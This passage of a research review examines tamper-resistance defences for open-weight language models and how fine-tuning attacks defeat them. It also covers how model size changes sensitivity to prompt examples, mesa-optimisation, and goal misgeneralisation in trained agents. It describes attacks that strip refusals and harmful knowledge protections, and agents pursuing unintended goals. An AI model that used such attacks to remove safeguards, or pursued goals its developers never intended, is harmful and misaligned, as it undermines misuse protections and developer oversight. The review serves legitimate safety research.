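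Random weights are the right comparison because an attacker with enough data and computing power can always train a new network. A defence can at most remove the head start that pretraining gives. MLAC requires developers to identify the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. The defended model still did well at identifying professions, but the outer loop had trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model would remain easy to fine-tune for other useful tasks.

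### Defending the two-weight model

In the two-weight model from the section on MAML, with a correct slope of 1, the loss after one step from $v = 0$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha u^2)^2$. MAML minimises this loss at $u = 3.16$. A defender who treats this task as the harmful one instead wants the loss to be high, and can either shrink $u$ until the step does almost nothing or enlarge it until the step overshoots badly.

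With $u = 0.1$ and $\alpha$ still 0.1, the first step moves the slope only to 0.001, a hundredth as far as it would from $u = 1$. The table shows what happens as training continues.

| Steps | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.402 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.149 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.008 |

The slope passes halfway on the 31st step, and a tester who stopped after ten steps would see almost no change. An undefended model with $u = 1$ reaches halfway in six steps, so the defence makes the first step a hundred times weaker but the whole attack only about five times longer. Each step increases $v$ a little, which in turn increases $u$, and while the slope is small their sum grows by about 10% per step, so making $u$ ten times smaller again would add only about 24 steps.

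The small $u$ blocks useful learning just as effectively. If the correct slope is −1 instead of 1, every number in the slope column changes sign and the losses stay the same. A larger network could in principle resist learning one task and still learn another, but this is difficult when both depend on the same features.

Enlarging $u$ gives a different kind of resistance. Starting from $u = 5$, the updates overshoot and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 9 in the first five steps, so the attack appears to be failing. But the overshooting also shrinks $u$, and the loss drops below 0.01 by the ninth step, which is sooner than the attack would succeed from $u = 0.1$.

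### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observed a similar pattern in a language model. When their outer loop simply raised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. Their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), uses a different measure of success:

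$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$a$ is a simulated attack chosen at random, $a(\theta)$ is the weights it produces, and the two $\lambda$ terms set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. For dangerous knowledge, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is lowest when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text. For refusals, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the model's ability to predict harmless text and keeps its activations on that text close to their original values.

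| | MAML | MLAC | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | One or a few steps on a new task | Up to 16 steps on the harmful task | 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning |
| Outer loop favours, after the inner loop | Low loss on the task | High loss on the harmful task | Uncertainty about dangerous text, or refusals |
| Outer loop favours, before the inner loop | Nothing | Low loss on the desired task | Ordinary ability, with little change in activations |

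To keep 64 inner steps affordable, TAR leaves out the second derivatives, as first-order MAML does.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing scores 25%. "Ordinary knowledge" is accuracy on a general exam that leaves out the related subjects.

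| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Ordinary knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The best of the earlier defences in the same comparison averaged 61.3% on biosecurity after the attacks, so TAR was a large improvement by this measure. However, it lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR version (61.7% in another passage of the paper). Some kinds of fine-tuning still defeated TAR in the biosecurity tests, which Tamirisa and colleagues attributed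 to the choice of attacks simulated in training.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the published biosecurity version of TAR. They used the developers' code to rerun three of the developers' attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, with an accuracy of about 45%. In the new tests, each attack's most successful run exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, but each came from a single run.

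An attacker can try again and keep the best result, so an average over attacks overstates the protection. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. The average was also weighted towards one kind of attack, because 20 of the 28 attacks Tamirisa and colleagues reported at the time were variants of the same fine-tuning on one dataset. They also claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, whereas the current text of their paper claims hundreds.

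Qi and colleagues also found evidence that TAR had hidden the dangerous knowledge rather than removed it. Fine-tuning on text that the defence was supposed to leave alone largely restored the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Another defence, RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. In neither case could the model have relearned the lost material from the fine-tuning data.

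In the attacks that TAR did resist, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients damaged the model and that much of TAR's protection depends on this instability. If so, TAR resembles the two-weight model at $u = 5$ more than at $u = 0.1$, even though Tamirisa and colleagues chose their loss to avoid early explosions. The newer version of TAR also reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions, and it answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

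They recommend narrower claims, like those made for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't guarantee that the safe would withstand a longer attack.

### Newer defences and longer attacks

A later study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging version of each. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. After the most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, including five with added defences such as TAR. According to an earlier review cited in the paper, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best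 resist several hundred.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, into two strategies. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and "self-destruction" defences to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability.

Booster, an anchoring method, penalises the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the harmful loss, that drop is approximately

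$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta - \alpha g_h) \approx \alpha\lVert g_h\rVert^2$$

so the penalty favours places where the harmful gradient is small. In the two-weight model at $v = 0$, the right-hand side is $\alpha u^2$, and the penalty would shrink $u$.

SEAM, a self-destruction method, trains a model so that the gradients of its harmful and ordinary losses, $g_h$ and $g_c$, point in opposing directions. Nichol and colleagues had shown that MAML makes gradients from the same task point in similar directions. A harmful training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the ordinary loss by about $-\alpha\, g_c \cdot g_h$. SEAM makes $g_c \cdot g_h$ negative, so each harmful step raises the ordinary loss and makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. This approximation holds only for small steps from the published weights, so it no longer applies once training has moved the model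 far from them.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences, including Booster but not SEAM, MLAC or TAR, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data in the ordinary way, for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the defended model more harmful. The increase was as small as 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, but averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

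One defence, VAA, trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights. It held on one model, Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069. However, the defended model's general ability score was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 without the defence. Self-destruction could also be too mild to deter anyone. With a method called CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Each run used a single random seed, so the ranking of the defences is uncertain, though the overall direction is clear.

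According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most developers of leading open-weight models don't report such tests, and it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from the pretraining data instead of trying to protect a model that had already learned it, because a model cannot quickly recover knowledge it never had. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text. They used keywords from papers on biological threats to flag documents that might be relevant. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore flagged documents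 that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They held out more than ten times as long as models that O'Brien and colleagues had given defences only after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The result fits the wrapper account, because fine-tuning has to teach a filtered model the subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already has. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and TAR's early figures also looked strong before anyone repeated the attacks.

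Filtering doesn't stop a model from learning in context. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering also seems better at limiting specialised knowledge than at preventing bad conduct. A model needs rare facts to help with a biological weapon, but it can learn enough from ordinary text to insult a user or give reckless advice.

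The protection that 10,000 steps provide depends on what they cost. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that they cost about $200 for a model of this size. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

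## Do larger models respond more strongly to small inputs?

Researchers have measured how model size affects prompting much more often than how it affects harmful fine-tuning. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones generally learn more from the examples in a prompt, even when the examples contradict their training. There is much less evidence that larger models are also more sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

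### GPT-3's eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight learned from 300 billion tokens and had the same context length, so neither factor can explain the differences in their results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the smallest and largest versions with no examples (zero-shot) and with 15 to 100 examples.

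| Test | 125M, zero-shot | 125M, with examples | 175B, zero-shot | 175B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 41.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 4.2 | 7.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Eight language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 40.6 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 67.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 42.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
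| Choosing the best ending (HellaSwag) | 33.7 | 33.5 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grew from 3.7 percentage points in the smallest model to 27.1 in the largest. On SuperGLUE, it grew from 9.6 to 15.0. On LAMBADA, the examples presented the task as filling in a blank, which raised the largest model's score but lowered the smallest's. Examples made almost no difference to either model on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, the gain peaked at 15.7 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and fell to 6.9 in the largest. Brown and colleagues took the general pattern as a sign that larger models may be better meta-learners.

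Some of these gains have little to do with learning. In one SuperGLUE task, models must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Without examples, all eight models scored 0%, although guessing would score about 50%. With examples, they scored between 50% and 55%. The examples apparently taught them how to answer but not much about the task, and the higher scores on this task alone added 6 to 7 points to the SuperGLUE gain at every model size.

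Percentage points also exaggerate the trend, because the same increase in log odds adds fewer points to a score near zero than to one of 14%. On WebQuestions, the examples raised the log odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 in the smallest model, 1.7 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.4 in the largest. These figures are rough, since they treat all questions as equally difficult. Still, they suggest that much of the larger models' extra gain on this test came from their higher scores without examples. GPT-3's results show that larger models do better with examples, but they are weaker evidence that each example has a larger effect.

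### Examples that contradict training

Flipped-label experiments test this more directly. Researchers swap the labels in the examples, so that enthusiastic film reviews are marked "negative", and then score the model's answers against the true labels. With two possible labels, a model that ignores the swapped labels keeps its high score, while one that follows them perfectly scores close to zero.

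Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested the effect of flipping labels, using 32 examples per prompt on six tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below chance. Google's PaLM is the cleanest comparison, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. But the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance, so that size was not enough to make a model follow flipped labels.

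Larger models also learned more from meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored near chance and the largest scored well above it.

Wei and colleagues called the ability to override prior knowledge "emergent", meaning it appears only in large enough models. Later experiments cast doubt on a sharp threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels. But his main measure could only be zero, because it counted answers that matched both the true label and its opposite. His accuracy figures are more informative. Eight flipped examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from over 90% to about 48% on two sets of film reviews, so the examples had a large effect but did not clearly override the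 model's prior knowledge.

Eight examples may have been too few. Bigelow and colleagues got a Llama model of the same size to adopt flipped labels, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt an unpleasant persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned some flipped-label tasks. But prior knowledge still matters with long prompts. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse on flipped labels than on normal ones, even with the most examples tested.

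Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the conflict between examples and prior knowledge in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each prompt had 12 labelled sentences, for example about animals or food, and came in two versions, one with the normal labels and one with the labels swapped. The margin is the log probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the influence of the examples and $P$ the influence of the words' ordinary meaning, then

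$$\text{normal margin} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped margin} = R - P$$

With normal labels, the two influences favour the same answer. With flipped labels, they oppose each other.

| Model size | $R$ (examples) | $P$ (word meaning) | Flipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. The two were evenly balanced in the smallest model, while the largest typically assigned the label supported by the examples nearly three times the probability of the other label. This is better evidence than GPT-3's scores that examples affect larger models more strongly, because $R$ is measured in log odds and every model saw the same number of examples.

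The change was also gradual. Accuracy can hide this, because a small shift in the margin can change many answers when the two labels are almost tied. That may be one reason the ability seemed to appear suddenly in earlier tests.

Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time. Some heads copied labels from matching examples, while others suppressed the words' ordinary meaning. The combined effect of the suppressing heads rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Larger Qwen models therefore seem better both at using the examples and at suppressing prior knowledge, at least in this simple labelling task.

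### Knowing when to ignore the examples

Following flipped labels is useful if a user has deliberately redefined the labels, but harmful if the flips are mistakes. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), larger models did better with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that correct labels mattered most for large models. These results qualify the earlier finding that random labels hardly lower accuracy.

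In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a rule in the examples should not apply. They wrote 3,500 prompts based on 700 false theories in subjects such as physics and history. In each prompt, several examples followed a false rule, and the final question asked for the real-world answer. They worded the prompts to hint that the rule might not apply, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory, without stating that it was false.

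Accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 72.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Among answers that matched either reality or the false rule, the share matching reality fell from 27.6% to 24.1% between the same two models. Removing the examples raised this share by an average of 29.8 points, so the examples caused much of the tendency to follow the false rule.

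The decline with size was small, and models that followed a false rule may have misunderstood which rule the question was about. Even so, models that were better at learning from examples were no better at ignoring them when they should.

Training had a larger effect than size. Two existing methods for improving in-context learning lowered the share of realistic answers by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues then trained models on pairs of prompts where the examples' rule applied to only one prompt in each pair. This raised the share of realistic answers by an average of 9.2 points across four models, and scores on the general test rose by 5.8. These are the developers' own results on their own benchmark, but they suggest that a model can learn more from good examples and follow fewer bad ones.

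### Format and order

Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can also change a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spacing and punctuation on 53 tasks, but kept the examples and their order the same. Across ten formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. Using larger models, adding examples or instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity.

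The scoring method explains only part of this. Sclar and colleagues got those figures by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the valid answers, so an unreadable reply could not count as wrong. The gaps were even larger when the model's text had to match the expected answer.

Prompt format can also distort comparisons between model sizes. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model outscored the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format. Researchers who test only one format could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of size.

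The order of the examples matters too. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same examples could move a model from near the best known results to random guessing. This happened at every model size they tested, and an order that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that order still matters and that it is hard to find one that works well everywhere.

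Gao and Gao's work suggests how a model can limit this problem. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about two dozen attention heads made the model less likely to choose whichever label had appeared most recently. Without these heads, the model favoured that label. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning on long prompts, where this bias lowers accuracy, would strengthen the heads, but 400 training steps left them about as strong as before.

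Newer models are still brittle, but there is no clear trend with size. The tests by Su and colleagues and by Romanou and colleagues, described in the first section, give conflicting results on whether the larger Llama model is steadier than the smaller one. One result suggests that larger models could be more easily distracted. In the 2024 paper on why larger models learn differently, larger models attended to irrelevant sentences as well as relevant ones, while smaller models focused on the relevant ones.

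### Separating size from other causes

A longer context window can make a model easier to redirect because it holds more examples, even if the model is no more sensitive to each one. Size and context can also reinforce each other. Wei and colleagues found that, in three model families, extra examples with meaningless labels helped larger models more than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of size, researchers therefore need to give every model the same number of examples, as Brown and colleagues did.

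Instruction tuning complicates the comparison further, because its effect depends on how developers do it. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better at learning meaningless labels, but its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were flipped. Tuning had apparently strengthened the influence of prior knowledge more than that of examples. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tuning made both influences about 2.5 times as strong, so the balance between them barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels so readily, was also instruction-tuned.

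Models from different companies differ in all these ways at once, and some companies do not publish their models' sizes. In Li and colleagues' test, the share of realistic answers ranged from 13.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That range is about 12 times the decline across the Qwen3 sizes, but it is almost useless for judging the effect of size.

Comparing two models at a single prompt length can even give the wrong answer about which one responds more strongly to examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, $N$ examples add $\gamma N^s$ to the starting log odds. Suppose model A starts with log odds of −4 for a harmful behaviour and has $\gamma = 1$. Model B has had more safety training, so it starts at −8, but each example counts twice as much, with $\gamma = 2$. Both models have $s = 0.5$.

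| Examples | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With four examples, model B looks much safer even though it is more sensitive, but with 64 it is slightly worse. A tester needs results for several numbers of examples to separate a model's starting point from the effect of each example.

### Larger models with safety training

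The evidence suggests that, among similarly trained models, larger ones usually learn more from examples and can more readily follow examples that contradict their prior knowledge. The best recent evidence comes from Qwen3 models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly base models without safety training, so applying the findings to the largest safety-trained models is an extrapolation.

Refusing a harmful request also differs from labelling a review. A model learns what "negative" means from ordinary text, and a larger model may learn it more thoroughly. Refusal depends mainly on later training, which developers can strengthen or change separately. Anthropic's 2024 finding that larger models often needed fewer harmful demonstrations more directly supports the worry that small inputs affect larger models more strongly, but safety training has changed since then.

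Some recent models do not fit the trend. In Dai and Patel's test, GPT-OSS-20B resisted harmful examples better than both a smaller model and two larger ones. In Liu and colleagues' small test of bad advice, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers. These results show that a highly capable model need not follow every pattern in its prompt. The models differed in more than size, so the results do not show that larger models are naturally safer.

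## Could a system that learns as it runs pursue an aim nobody trained?

In the cases so far, the harmful pattern came from outside the system, in wrong labels, bad advice in a prompt or harmful training data. An older worry is that a network that learns while it runs might pursue an aim of its own, different from the one its developers rewarded, and that they might not notice until circumstances changed. There is good evidence that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but much less evidence that such agents search for ways to achieve it.

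### The argument about learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well by an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works internally, so useful behaviour is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

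A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that lower a loss. The network it produces may be one too, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training on varied tasks can favour a network that searches for or learns good actions while it runs.
2. Such a network chooses its actions by some internal objective.
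3. Training scores the network's behaviour and does not check that objective directly.
4. Two objectives can lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour elsewhere.

If all four are true, a network could do everything its developers wanted in training and then competently pursue something else. In symbols,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

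The outer loop selects the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores highest on the developers' objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The network selects that policy using its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, which affects the outer loop only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose agents are rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors then earns the same reward in training as one that seeks red things. Their rewards would differ in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

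Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. They thought the closest existing research was meta-RL, and named RL² and the similar agents of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues.

### Why varied tasks might favour search

There are two ways to get good behaviour in a new situation. The outer loop can tune the right responses in advance, or the network can work out what to do on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model that measures both kinds of effort in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. If the outer loop has $P$ bits to spend and there are $N$ situations, each needing its own policy, the total effort that benefits each situation is

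$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Here $x$ is how much searching the network does when it runs, and $f(x)$ is the effort the outer loop uses to build a network that can search that much. The outer loop must divide its remaining effort among all $N$ situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. The table shows the best split for an invented case with $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$.

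| Situations | Bits per situation, tuning alone | Best split: from tuning | Best split: from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 4,999.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 500 | 495 | 10 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two situations, but it is the only thing worth building when there are 200. The model's assumption that no two situations have anything in common exaggerates this effect, because the outer loop can tune a response once for all the situations it suits.

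Hubinger and colleagues give other reasons to expect learned search. A general method for solving mazes takes less space in a network than the solutions to many separate mazes, and memory lets a network spread a long calculation over several steps. They also give reasons to doubt it. Penalising slow computation should favour ready-made responses, and a system with a search program already built in has less need to learn one. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search method whose parts are useless until they are all in place.

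Training can sometimes overcome that last obstacle, since it finds induction heads even though their two halves are also nearly useless on their own. Gibson and colleagues' small transformer also supports the model's main prediction, because more varied training led it to learn a general method. But that method was counting symbols, which involves no search through plans. Von Oswald's transformers come closer to the definition because their layers reduce a measurable error on the examples, but they only fit a line. These results are good evidence that varied training favours learning inside a network, and weaker evidence that it favours search.

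### The Botvinick debate

In August 2020, Adam Scholl summarised an interview with the DeepMind neuroscientist Matt Botvinick in a forum post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network by reward on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm had appeared in its activations. Botvinick said they had not set out to build one. The group concluded that a memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks were together sufficient for this to happen. Scholl called the result "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce learned optimisers.

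Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that cannot see which arm of a bandit gives a reward has to rely on what happened on earlier pulls, so any good policy must depend on its history. Shah agreed that the learning took place in the activations, and he thought it reasonable to say that training had produced a separate learning algorithm. But he argued that anyone who knew the theory would have expected this, so it was no reason to become more worried.

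Scholl later added a note that Hubinger disagreed with him too. One reply to the post pointed out that the experiments gave no evidence about the networks' internal structure, which Hubinger's definition requires.

Another commenter suggested that the agent might follow a very simple rule, such as choosing, 90% of the time, the image with the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise choosing at random. A further reply was that these networks do something more sophisticated and track the same evidence as a Bayes-optimal player. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of trained and optimal agents supports this reply, at least for simple tasks. But an agent can track evidence accurately without having an objective. In a bandit whose arms give a reward with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it needs only a running tally of the evidence and a fixed rule for choosing the arm that the tally favours.

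In the two-step task, the agent switched actions after an unlikely move took it to a room that gave a reward. This looks like better evidence of search because planning would produce the switch, but a table with eight entries, one for each combination of action, room and result, would produce it too.

Shah was right about the strength of the evidence. Duan and colleagues had designed RL² to learn in its activations, so its success is not evidence that learned optimisers arise without being designed. It remained unclear whether such an agent represents an objective, and neither side had an experiment that could settle the question.

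An adaptive policy therefore need not have a goal in Hubinger's sense. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent can competently do the wrong thing even without representing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the aim that an agent's behaviour appears to serve its "behavioural objective", and researchers can study it by putting the agent in a new situation.

### Agents that kept the wrong goal

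Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as one of the ways in which AI systems can become misaligned. If $R$ is the intended reward, $R'$ a different one, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones, an agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises when

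$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

where $\pi^R$ is a policy that maximises $R$. In training, the agent's behaviour suits both rewards. In the new environments, it suits only the wrong one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still skilfully reached the end and generally ignored the coin.

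The agent's score can make this failure look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to lie in its path. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

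In two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to choose between things that had gone together in training:

- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

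It can be hard to say what single goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood next to the end wall, with or without a coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. If the policy had also learned to be at the wall, the agent would have stopped there. The policy had instead learned to move right, and neither goal matched the reward, which was for reaching the coin.

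These experiments strongly support the claim that training can fail to distinguish between two goals. They provide little evidence about learned optimisers, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. Their agents had no memory of earlier steps, so they could not learn as they ran, and a fixed habit of moving right would explain the CoinRun result without any search.

Placing coins randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to correct the goal after training. Their method compared images from the original and altered levels and produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. After further practice on the altered levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. That extra practice makes the comparison with the original agent uneven, and Aligned AI, the company that published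 the result, owns the method.

### When an agent can see that it is failing

An agent that observes its own rewards could in principle notice and correct its mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did not. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. Much like a meta-RL agent, it had a memory and received its past rewards as an input. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow this partner and remember the route.

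The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent was skilled at following a partner, so it followed this one too, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it just got stuck, which would usually have lowered its score only a little.

The partners in training had never led the agent wrong, so the agent had little opportunity in the outer loop to learn that penalties can mean the partner is mistaken. It adapted quickly within each episode, but to its partner's path instead of its own rewards. An agent that can learn from experience therefore may not use the evidence that would correct its goal.

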